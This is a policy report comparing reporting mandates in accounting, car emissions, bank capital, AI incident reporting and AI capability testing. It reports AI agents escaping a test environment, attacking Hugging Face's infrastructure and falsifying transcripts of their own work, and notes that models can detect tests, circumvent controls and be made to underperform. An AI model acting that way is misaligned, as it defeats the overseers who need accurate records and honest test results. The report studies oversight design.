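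### Accounting: the same standards with and without enforcement

From 2005 the EU required listed companies to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) instead of each country's own rules. Supporters expected this to help investors compare companies across borders, which would make shares cheaper to trade.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tested this by measuring liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a share. If buyers offer €9.90 for a share and sellers ask €10.10, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses 20 cents. Good accounts should narrow that gap, because traders worry less that the other side knows something they don't.

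Christensen and colleagues compared quarterly data from countries that did and did not adopt IFRS. They also surveyed regulators, auditors and academics to find out when each of 56 countries had substantially changed its enforcement of financial reporting between 2001 and 2009. These changes included creating a new supervisory agency and starting to check accounts without waiting for a complaint.

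Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in five countries that strengthened enforcement as IFRS accounting standards became compulsory: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. Trading costs fell by an average of $350,000 to $1.5 million per company a year. Christensen and colleagues found little evidence of any gain in countries that adopted the same standards without changing enforcement, even those with strong legal systems.

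This comparison alone can't separate the effects of standards from those of enforcement, because the five countries changed both at the same time. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which only one changed.

- Some companies had chosen IFRS before it became compulsory, so the mandate hardly altered their own accounts. Their liquidity still rose, but only in the EU countries that changed enforcement.
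- Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey strengthened enforcement after they had adopted IFRS. Japan did so without adopting it. Liquidity rose around these changes too.

Companies that already used IFRS are the most relevant to the question of common protocols, because any benefit from comparability itself should have reached them when their rivals switched to the same standards. Those in countries without new enforcement saw no such gain, which casts doubt on a widespread benefit from everyone using one standard.

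Barth and Israeli (2013) read the same results differently in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*. They argue that both changes were necessary and that combining them produced the largest gains. Christensen and colleagues accept that enforcement may need good standards to work. They also warn that other reforms, such as new audit rules, may have coincided with the enforcement changes. Japan is evidence against the need for IFRS in particular, but it is one country and already had detailed accounting standards of its own.

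Neither reading suggests that a common standard is enough. Accountants have to estimate many figures, such as how much of a doubtful debt a customer will repay. A manager who wants to report higher profits can put an optimistic estimate in the correct format, and will hesitate only if someone may ask for the evidence.

An enforcement body can fail to expose fraud in the reports it checks. Germany's panel for examining companies' financial reports began work in 2005. It opened an examination of the German payments company Wirecard in 2019 but had not exposed the fraud when Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Germany later transferred the panel's work to the state financial regulator.

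### Car emissions: a test that carmakers could prepare for

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Every carmaker must measure emissions with the same laboratory test, in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. This mandate therefore prescribes the method much more tightly than a reporting rule does.

For years, official emissions figures fell much faster than emissions on the road. Carmakers could legally lower a test car's figure by, for instance, fully charging its battery or fitting tyres that rolled easily, without lowering the emissions of the cars they sold. The old test was also gentler than normal driving.

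In 2017 the EU began replacing its old emissions test for cars with a more realistic one, the WLTP. Since 2021 new cars have also carried meters that record how much fuel they use on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), traces the gap between test results and results on the road.

| Year of registration | Type of car | Official test | Road emissions above the official figure |
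|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Combustion engine | Old | 4% |
| 2016 | Combustion engine | Old | 37% |
| 2021 | Combustion engine | WLTP | 18% |
| 2023 | Combustion engine | WLTP | 19% |
| 2021 | Plug-in hybrid | WLTP | 265% |
| 2023 | Plug-in hybrid | WLTP | 401% |

The size of the gap depends on the source. Fuel records that drivers upload to a German website show a gap of 11% to 12% for combustion cars registered between 2021 and 2023, which is lower than the meter data shows. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), which combined 15 data sources, gave 39% for 2017. For cars registered in 2021, the Commission found gaps of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The sources agree that the new test was a clear improvement but did not remove the gap.

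Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery or an engine, so their official emissions figure depends on how much of the distance regulators assume drivers cover on electricity. If that assumption is wrong, the figure can be far off even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the test assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 32 grams. If owners drive only 25% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 120 grams, nearly four times as much.

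The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but carmakers want the change cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The sixfold figure comes from Transport & Environment, a campaign group that analysed meter data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. The cars emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre, compared with an official figure of 24.

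Because of the gap, the limits have also reduced real emissions less than official ones. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%. Carmakers reduced real emissions mostly by selling electric cars, which have no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road, and very little by improving engines.

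Volkswagen illegally installed software that recognised an official test for air pollutants and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software was in about 590,000 US cars from model years 2009 to 2016. AI models that recognise when someone is testing them create a similar problem for evaluators.

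Official tests missed Volkswagen's software because it hid the cars' excess emissions during every test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first signs of it by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the EPA and California regulators uncovered the software after that independent analysis. The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and added screening for such software to its checks a week later.

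US law had prohibited Volkswagen's software throughout. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, on top of earlier settlements. The two payments come to about $7,300 per car. But a manager who expected only a 5% chance of detection would have put the expected cost at $365 per car, which might have looked cheaper than a system that kept the engine's emissions low all the time.

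Enforcement in Europe was weaker still, according to Transport & Environment (2016). It claimed that no national regulator had checked cars on the road or enforced the ban on such software, which had been law since 2007. National authorities approved cars for the whole EU market, so a strict authority risked losing business to those in other countries.

The EU then introduced a road test for NOx, required checks on cars already in use and let third parties run tests, according to a 2019 briefing by the European Court of Auditors. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. The original proposal would have temporarily allowed 128 on the road, but the final rule allowed 168, according to Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea*. The auditors warned that carmakers might adapt their cars to the road test too. According to EUbusiness,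 they also doubted that many third parties could afford to run tests. In roadside measurements since then, diesel cars that had to pass the road test emitted much less NOx than earlier models.

For CO₂, the EU went further and began collecting data from meters in the cars people drive. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans, too many for a carmaker to prepare for a test. However, the meter data has not yet affected carmakers' targets, and the gap between official and real-world emissions for plug-in hybrids widened during the first three years of measurement. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a correction that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if its gap grows.

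### Bank capital: one formula, many models

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Under the international Basel rules, the minimum is 8% of a bank's "risk-weighted assets", which count safe loans at a small part of their value and risky loans at more. Since a 2004 agreement, large banks have been able to calculate the weights with their own models if their supervisor approves.

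In 2013 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes international bank capital rules, asked large international banks to assess identical investments. For one diversified trading portfolio, the banks' models produced capital requirements from about €13 million to €34 million. Differences between the supervisors' rules explained part of the range. Each bank would have reported its result under the same heading in its accounts.

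A second exercise gave 32 banks the same borrowers to assess. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although for most banks the effect was less than one point. The Committee also studied more than 100 banks' actual portfolios, and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to differences in what they owned. The models therefore had some value, but a reader of published accounts could not tell a safe bank from one with an optimistic model.

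The supervisors could see this only because they had every bank assess the same portfolio. The figures in banks' published reports had varied for years, but a bank with a low figure could say it had chosen its borrowers carefully.

In 2017 the Basel Committee restricted the use of models for some types of lending and set a floor under their results, so that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The EU introduced the floor at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026 and will raise it to 72.5% by 2030, with some temporary exceptions.

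Suppose two banks hold identical loans worth €100 billion, for which the standard formula gives risk-weighted assets of €80 billion. The full floor is then €58 billion.

| | Optimistic bank | Cautious bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets by its own model | €30 billion | €60 billion |
| Capital required without a floor | €2.4 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets with the floor | €58 billion | €60 billion |
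| Capital required with the floor | €4.64 billion | €4.8 billion |

The floor doesn't bring the two models' results any closer together, but it removes most of the reward for optimism. However, a third bank whose result was equally low because its loans really were safer would have to hold the same €4.64 billion as the optimistic bank. It would then have less reason to choose safe borrowers whenever the standard formula treats them like risky ones.

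### Comparable information or uniform paperwork?

The table compares the five industries by what the law standardized and who could check the result.

| Mandate | What became uniform | What still differed | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation reports | Terms, deadlines and database | Willingness to report, depth of analysis | National authorities, with limited staff |
| US automated-vehicle crashes | Form and reporting criteria | Share of crashes detected, miles driven | NHTSA, mainly for crashes it knows about |
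| EU accounts | Accounting standards | Managers' estimates | Auditors, and enforcement bodies in some countries |
| EU car emissions | Laboratory procedure | Preparation for the test, use on the road | At first hardly anyone; later road testers and meters in each new car |
| Bank capital | Minimum ratio and reporting | The model behind each risk weight | Supervisors, by giving banks the same portfolio |

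Mandates produced comparable information when an outsider could establish the same fact independently. University researchers drove Volkswagens on the road to test their emissions, and supervisors gave many banks the same portfolio to assess. Neither group had to trust the companies' own accounts or read every detail of their methods. NHTSA has no similar way to count crashes that manufacturers never hear about.

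More precise forms are a poor substitute for such a check. The laboratory test for cars was the most tightly prescribed procedure of the five, and carmakers learned to do well at it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Once people are rewarded for meeting a measure, it tends to stop measuring what it used to. A regulator can limit the damage by changing the test without warning or by measuring ordinary use, but both make results harder to reproduce because conditions, such as traffic in a road test, vary between tests.

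Enforcement mattered in both the accounting study and the Volkswagen case, but penalties can also discourage reporting. If a regulator fined carmakers for each crash, the one with the best sensors would pay the most, unless the regulator also punished failures to detect crashes. The FAA avoided a similar problem by forgiving honest mistakes, because it could not have discovered most of them itself.

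A regulator therefore has to know what it will use the information for before it decides how strictly to enforce. To discover new hazards, it needs many candid reports, but it doesn't need to know what share is missing. To rank companies or set limits, it also needs to know how many events went unreported at each company, how much activity produced all the events, and whether the company's figures remain accurate outside the official test.

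## Can a mandate make incident reports complete and comparable?

A mandate can make developers answer the same questions about an incident and add missing details later. But the authorities will still miss important events that the legal definition leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to the EU, but California's definition did not require a report. The authorities also can't compare companies' totals if some companies notice more of their incidents than others.

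### One breach, several definitions

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyber-attacks with some of their safeguards lowered. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by a legal research institute, reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack. Some of them falsified the transcripts of their own work. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

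Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. But an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state's law require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The falsified transcripts come closer to the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, but deception counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI argues that a developer cannot judge that with confidence. The law also covers only models above a computing threshold, and public information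 doesn't show whether the internal model exceeded it.

In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, although the AI Act alone might not have required it to. The act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, and only serious harm to property plausibly fits. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Lawmakers wrote that definition for AI products with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither binds a court.

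It was also unclear whether the act covered the internal model's actions, because the act applies to models on the EU market. LawAI read the act as covering the whole breach, including what the internal model did, because Sol took part in the attack. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

| Rule | Definition that mattered | Result for the breach |
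|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No report required, according to state officials |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, according to Sidhu and colleagues | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act, read alone | Serious harm to property | Possibly no report |
| EU Code of Practice and Commission guidelines | Serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI notified the AI Office |
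| Federal practices of October 2026 | Uninstructed behaviour that undermines the operator's controls | Would probably qualify, but reporting is voluntary |

Developers did not report every similar case under the European rules. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason. A developer could also use that uncertainty to avoid reporting.

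### Four forms compared

Once an event is reportable, the form determines what the authority learns about it. Sidhu and colleagues compare three forms and propose a fourth. The three are the OECD's list of 29 criteria, the European Commission's template, and a set of components that Dixon and Frase proposed in 2025 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their description of the Commission's template mentions serial numbers and firmware, so it probably fits the Commission's form for high-risk products better than the one for general-purpose models.

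| Subject | OECD | CSET | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of the incident | Circumstances in which the incident unfolded | Start, end and detection dates | The same three dates, each marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| AI system | How people used it, its autonomy, other systems involved | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Database number, serial or batch number, software version | Name, version and intended use, repeated for each system involved |
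| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left for the final report | Suspected factors, from a list and in the reporter's own words |
| Harm | Type and severity | Adds whether the harm can be repaired, whether people could avoid it and how often it occurs | Main types of harm and their severity | Type, economic damage and number of people affected |
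| Who was affected | Groups such as children, businesses or trade unions | Entities and individuals | Users | Users and non-users |

The forms differ partly because their designers want reports for different purposes. A serial number helps an authority find a faulty product, while a detailed list of causes helps researchers look for patterns across hundreds of cases. Sidhu and colleagues see no consensus on whether a report should explain an incident or just show that someone ought to investigate it. If a government combined the four forms to serve every purpose, the result would be very long. Some European aviation authorities already say that entering the required detail leaves them too little time for analysis.

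Incident reports on AI agents need fields that reports on ordinary products don't. An agent can go wrong over hundreds of steps, each harmless by itself, so a single input and output may not explain the failure. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated and what it exchanged with other agents. They focused on attacks against agents, but suggest that the same description could be used when an agent is the attacker.

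### The breach on one form

The next table fills in the main fields of Sidhu and colleagues' template for the Hugging Face breach. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the first report would have been due on 25 July. The entries are a reconstruction from later accounts, not OpenAI's actual notice, and the last column is a judgement about what the company could have known by 25 July.

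| Field | Possible entry on 25 July | Knowable by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial | Yes |
| Start date | Before 9 July if the escape counts, 11 July if the attack on Hugging Face does | Estimate only |
| Detection date | By 16 July for Hugging Face, 20 July for OpenAI | Yes |
| End date | Unknown | **No** |
| What the system did | Agents left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure | In outline |
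| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model | Names yes, each model's share of the attack **no** |
| Intended use | "Other": internal test of cyber-attack skills | Yes |
| Impacted parties | Hugging Face, possibly others | Partly |
| Harm type | "Other": unauthorized access | Partly |
| Number of people affected | Unknown | **No** |
| Economic damage | Unknown | **No** |
| Suspected contributing factors | Model behaviour, weak isolation of the test | Suspicion only |

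OpenAI could have filed a report by the deadline, and an authority could have used it to warn other companies and decide whether to investigate. But most of the fields for the incident's size would have been empty or provisional.

The template also leaves room for disagreement. It defines the end date as the day the contributing system returned to normal functioning, which is clearer than the Commission's undefined field, but normal functioning is hard to define for a model still under test. Two entries had to go under "other" because the listed uses include hiring and medical diagnosis but not internal testing, and the listed harms don't include unauthorized access. Both options would be easy to add. Without them, if every developer used this form, official statistics would group an attack by 700 agents with every other unlisted harm.

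### Which events should developers have to report?

Most official definitions require harm, which makes reports fewer and easier to verify. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty makes more work for both those who report and the authority, particularly if officials review each report by hand. The argument for including near misses is that luck can determine whether an escaped agent does damage. If Hugging Face's defences had held, OpenAI's controls would still have failed in the same way, and other developers would have had just as much to learn. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable partly for this reason.

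A near miss is harder to define, because somebody has to judge what could have happened. LawAI would avoid much of that by listing events that a developer can observe. Its proposed amendments to California's law would make these reportable whether or not any harm followed:

- unauthorized access to the weights of an unreleased model, or their modification or theft
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
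- a cyber-attack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

This list would have covered both Hugging Face and RubyGems, but the second item may be too broad. A coding agent that finds another way to run a blocked command has circumvented a control, and a large developer might see that happen many times a day in training. A mandate could instead require full reports for events that reach outside the company and a regular summary of the rest.

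LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and other events that they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. A duty based on the developer's own opinion creates little legal uncertainty, but it is hard to enforce because a company that never forms an opinion about an event doesn't have to report it.

The Hugging Face breach is also the strongest argument for covering training, testing and internal use, as GovAI proposes, because no customer was using the internal model. LawAI would have California require a company with even one frontier model to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. Smaller models may soon match today's frontier models as training becomes more efficient, and a threshold based on computing power would miss them.

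Developers reasonably object that they deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a duty to report every instance would penalize the companies that test most. California's reporting rules already exclude deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A mandate could extend this exclusion by treating whatever happens inside a test environment as a test result, and anything that leaves it as an incident.

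### One report or several?

A single report with a generous deadline takes less work and contains fewer guesses, but a regulator that waits for certainty can't warn anyone in time. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, before OpenAI and METR published their findings later that month. The state would then have had no way to require the rest of the information, because amended reports are optional and LawAI finds nothing in the law that lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

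Staged reports avoid this choice, and the EU's Code already requires them. Sidhu and colleagues would first ask for what a reporter can reasonably know, such as the system, the main harms and the suspected causes. Follow-up and final reports would add details. The authority would give each incident a number for later reports to cite. Without one, an analyst could count three reports about one breach as three breaches.

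Staged reporting makes statistics harder to compare, because a figure that a company marks as estimated in its first report may change several times. Two companies' totals are comparable only at the same reporting stage. Authorities could publish provisional and final figures separately, as statistical offices do for economic growth.

### Who should receive, investigate and publish?

Companies will care who reads their incident reports, which may contain trade secrets, evidence of wrongdoing and instructions for repeating an attack. In the United States, federal practices direct voluntary reports to AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The NIST centre, CAISI, is an independent body within the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have started reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer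 might hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to officials who report to the White House, and the public might distrust how those officials respond.

California's Office of Emergency Services could reduce duplicate reporting by designating federal rules or guidance whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The statute, as posted on CounselStack, allows this even if the federal rules or guidance don't require a report to California.

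Nobody outside OpenAI had a duty to investigate the Hugging Face breach. European law requires the developer to analyse the root cause, but it doesn't require an independent investigation. According to GovAI, voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An outside investigator who needs the developer's permission can see only what the developer agrees to show.

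A developer should still do much of the investigating, because it knows its own systems and can start at once. Deciding who can check its work is harder. GovAI would require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. CSET recommends an independent agency to find facts that can't be known when a company files its report. LawAI would give California's existing office similar powers, letting it compel records and testimony, set questions for the developer to answer, and examine the systems with outside experts.

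A new agency would be more independent of the regulators, whose own mistakes may have contributed to an incident. Adding powers to an existing office would be faster, but the office would need expensive specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Either would be better able than a voluntary investigator to establish facts that a developer would rather not disclose.

Little of what California learns from incident reports reaches the people who could use it. The state may not pass them to other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public gets only annual aggregate information. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to those developers and anonymized public findings. GovAI also proposes that officials check that the company made the changes it promised. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may often be able to guess which one an anonymized report describes, especially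 if the breach was in the news.

Publishing reports in full also carries risks. Experts in the study by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A public summary of the cause and remedy, and a restricted version with the technical details, would serve most readers at lower risk.

### Candour and liability

A company that reports an incident gives regulators, customers and victims a description of its own failure. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, raises this problem for Gold Eagle, a federal scheme through which AI developers and others share information about software vulnerabilities and model behaviour. It argues that companies will hesitate to share information if doing so exposes them to liability.

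A safe harbour is a legal promise to waive or reduce penalties for what a party reports in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting one to encourage early and candid reports. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the developer can still be liable for the underlying conduct. LawAI describes a stronger version, in which reporters are safe from sanctions, as in aviation. It also describes a softer one, in which the AI Office would presume good faith in companies that report all their incidents and would focus on monitoring them.

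In October, the US government's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. The government then moved towards leniency. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to an unnamed official cited in a Bloomberg report, which Shorouk News relays in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

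News accounts differ on whom the liability relief would protect. Bloomberg reports that it is meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. He quotes a statement about organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits victims better than developers. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA, also links the protection to operators of critical infrastructure and treats reporting standards for AI developers as a separate project. If the last two accounts are right, the policy would help a company in Hugging Face's position but do little for one in OpenAI's.

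The advice would have limits even for the companies it covers. Federal agencies can decide not to act, but a state attorney general or a customer can still sue.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it shields negligence. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, makes a related argument against a Senate telecommunications bill that would limit both the liability of large technology firms and the states' power to act against them. The worry with AI is that a developer could save money by isolating its tests poorly, report the resulting breach and pay nothing.

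Suppose a developer, Alder, has an incident that carries a fine of 10, and the authorities discover one in five hidden incidents. Alder reports the incident only if that costs less than hiding it.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Alder's choice | What the incident costs Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10, reported or not | 10 | 2 | Silence | 2 |
| Safe harbour cuts the fine to 1 for reported incidents | 1 | 2 | Report | 1 |
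| Fine of 10 if reported, 60 if hidden | 10 | 12 | Report | 10 |

The safe harbour gets Alder to report the incident, but the critics are right that it also weakens Alder's reason to prevent the next one by halving what an incident costs. This effect is smaller than it looks, because without the safe harbour Alder would usually have escaped the fine by staying silent. A heavy penalty for hiding incidents preserves the incentives both to report and to prevent them, but only if the authorities find enough of the hidden incidents.

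Lawmakers can also narrow the protection. They could bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them use facts they establish in other ways. They could exclude gross negligence and deliberate violations, as European aviation law does, and preserve victims' claims. They could also require a prompt report and a completed repair. But each exception makes the protection less certain, and a company's lawyers may advise against reporting if they can't tell whether an incident counts as gross negligence.

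Experience with cybersecurity is a reason for caution about the benefits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection for exchanging information about threats. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the law has achieved far less than officials' enthusiasm for it suggests, but CNA reports that industry still considers it essential. Legal protection removes one reason for companies to withhold information, but it doesn't remove their fear of bad publicity.

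### Why the counts would still differ

Even a company with nothing to fear from reporting can report only the incidents it notices. Automated monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies also set their monitors to different sensitivities. A more sensitive monitor catches more incidents but produces more false alarms, and staff who face too many may start to miss real incidents. Companies have no common standard for sorting alerts, so one might treat an event as an incident and another might not.

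Published policies don't show which company detects more incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that xAI describes real-time monitoring with alerts, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions monitoring and an incident response plan without operational details. OpenAI could still have the better monitoring system.

A mandate that requires companies to report incidents but not to look for them rewards companies that look less, as with carmakers' crash reports. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It sees a similar weakness in the quarterly summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California, since a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Sidhu and colleagues propose that organizations set targets for the average time they take to detect an incident, and that missing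 a target trigger steps such as an external audit.

These duties would narrow the differences in monitoring, but an authority would still need to measure the differences that remain. It could stage harmless incidents inside each company, say 50 at Alder and 50 at Birch, and count how many the company's monitoring caught.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Staged incidents detected | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
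| Real incidents reported | 18 | 9 |
| Estimated real total | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 | 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 |
| Range from uncertainty about detection (95%) | 19 to 23 | 21 to 47 |

Birch reported half as many incidents as Alder but probably had more. The ranges overlap slightly, so even 50 staged incidents aren't enough to be sure which company had more. The estimates are also accurate only if staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, which may not be true of failures that nobody has imagined. To compare risk, the authority would also have to divide each total by how much work the company's agents did.

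Reliable logs would help investigators more than they would help statisticians. GovAI wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of linking actions to the agent responsible. Better attribution might have helped OpenAI trace the attack in less than four days. The falsified transcripts show why agents should not be able to edit records of their own actions. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that reveal any unauthorized change.

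How long developers keep the logs matters too. The AI Act's logging rules, which apply to high-risk systems, set a minimum of six months and don't specify fields for tool use, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognizes an attack that built up slowly. OpenAI apparently took about seven months to notice that a model had uploaded a file in order to cite it, so a log kept only for the minimum period would have been deleted by then. LawAI proposes keeping evidence of an incident for five years, but that helps only if the log still exists when someone discovers the incident. Keeping every log for longer would close that gap, but it would also mean storing more of what users typed, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even from anonymized records.

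## Can a mandate fix how dangerous capabilities are tested?

A law can make developers publish how they tested a model, and it can give outside testers the time and access to check the results. Making every developer run the same test is harder, because evaluators still disagree about method and a test can stop being useful in little more than a year. It is hardest to set common thresholds, the test results that would require any developer to add safeguards or stop.

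A company may prefer not to disclose an incident, but it expects to publish test results when it launches a model, so the main risk with testing is that it picks settings that give a convenient score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, that means a low score, which a developer can get by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

### What government evaluators agree on

The widest agreement comes from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agree on. The last column of the table adds what each point still leaves the evaluator to decide.

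| Subject | What evaluators should do | What they can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | State before the test what it is for | The purpose |
| Transparency | Report methods and choices so that others can repeat the test | Which sensitive details to withhold |
| Settings | Test best-case performance or expected real use, depending on the purpose | Which of the two to test |
| Quality checks | Look for faults, for example by reading transcripts | How many transcripts to read |
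| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation by itself, including how they drew out the model's abilities | The layout of the report |
| Clarity | Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists | Which findings to put first |
| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and use realistic set-ups | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether results hold across them | Which languages to test |

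The point about settings matters most to lawmakers. Two testers can both follow the consensus and publish very different scores if one looks for the most a model can do and the other tests typical use. A government could cite the list to justify requiring testers to disclose their methods, but not to justify requiring a particular method. CAISI, the US member, calls the consensus "preliminary".

The members left five questions open:

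- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm
- what to test first when money, staff and time are short
- which information to share and which to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model alone.

UK AISI reports that institutes in Singapore, Canada and France have since published papers on three of these, but each paper comes from a single institute.

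The network's written guidance covers less than a regulator would need. NAAIMES leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, expert assessment, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. A government needs several of those to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The institutes have run joint tests of agents, but UK AISI says they focused on problems of method because agent testing is so new.

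AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a separate effort that reaches beyond governments. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The organizers registered the procedure in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules to get a preferred answer.

### Disclosure of test conditions

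Disclosure is the easiest thing to mandate, since the institutes already agree on the principle and the developer has most of the information on file. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the version of the test code, the final settings, and the settings they tried and discarded.

A mandate should require developers to report the test settings they tried and discarded. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on a cyber-attack test and reports the one with the lowest score. If it had to disclose only the final prompt, regulators would not learn about the other 19.

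To avoid tuning a test to its own questions, the network splits the tasks into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. With 200 tasks, Alder might explore with 4, tune on 146 and report results on 50. This makes the final score fairer but less precise. If the model solves about half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is 14 percentage points on 50 tasks, compared with 7 on all 200.

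Failures also need an explanation, because a model may fail a task either for lack of ability or because a tool crashed and nobody repaired it. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators summarize each failed run, so that a third party could read the transcripts and check the reason given. Some failures count as genuine only if the evaluators had already tried to fix the problem on a separate set of tasks. A developer that put little effort into testing would find this check hard to pass.

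Transcripts let people recheck results long after a test. The coding benchmark SWE-bench publishes the logs of submissions to its leaderboard. NIST recounts that when people discovered that models could exploit the history of earlier code changes, they could use these logs to measure the effect on old scores.

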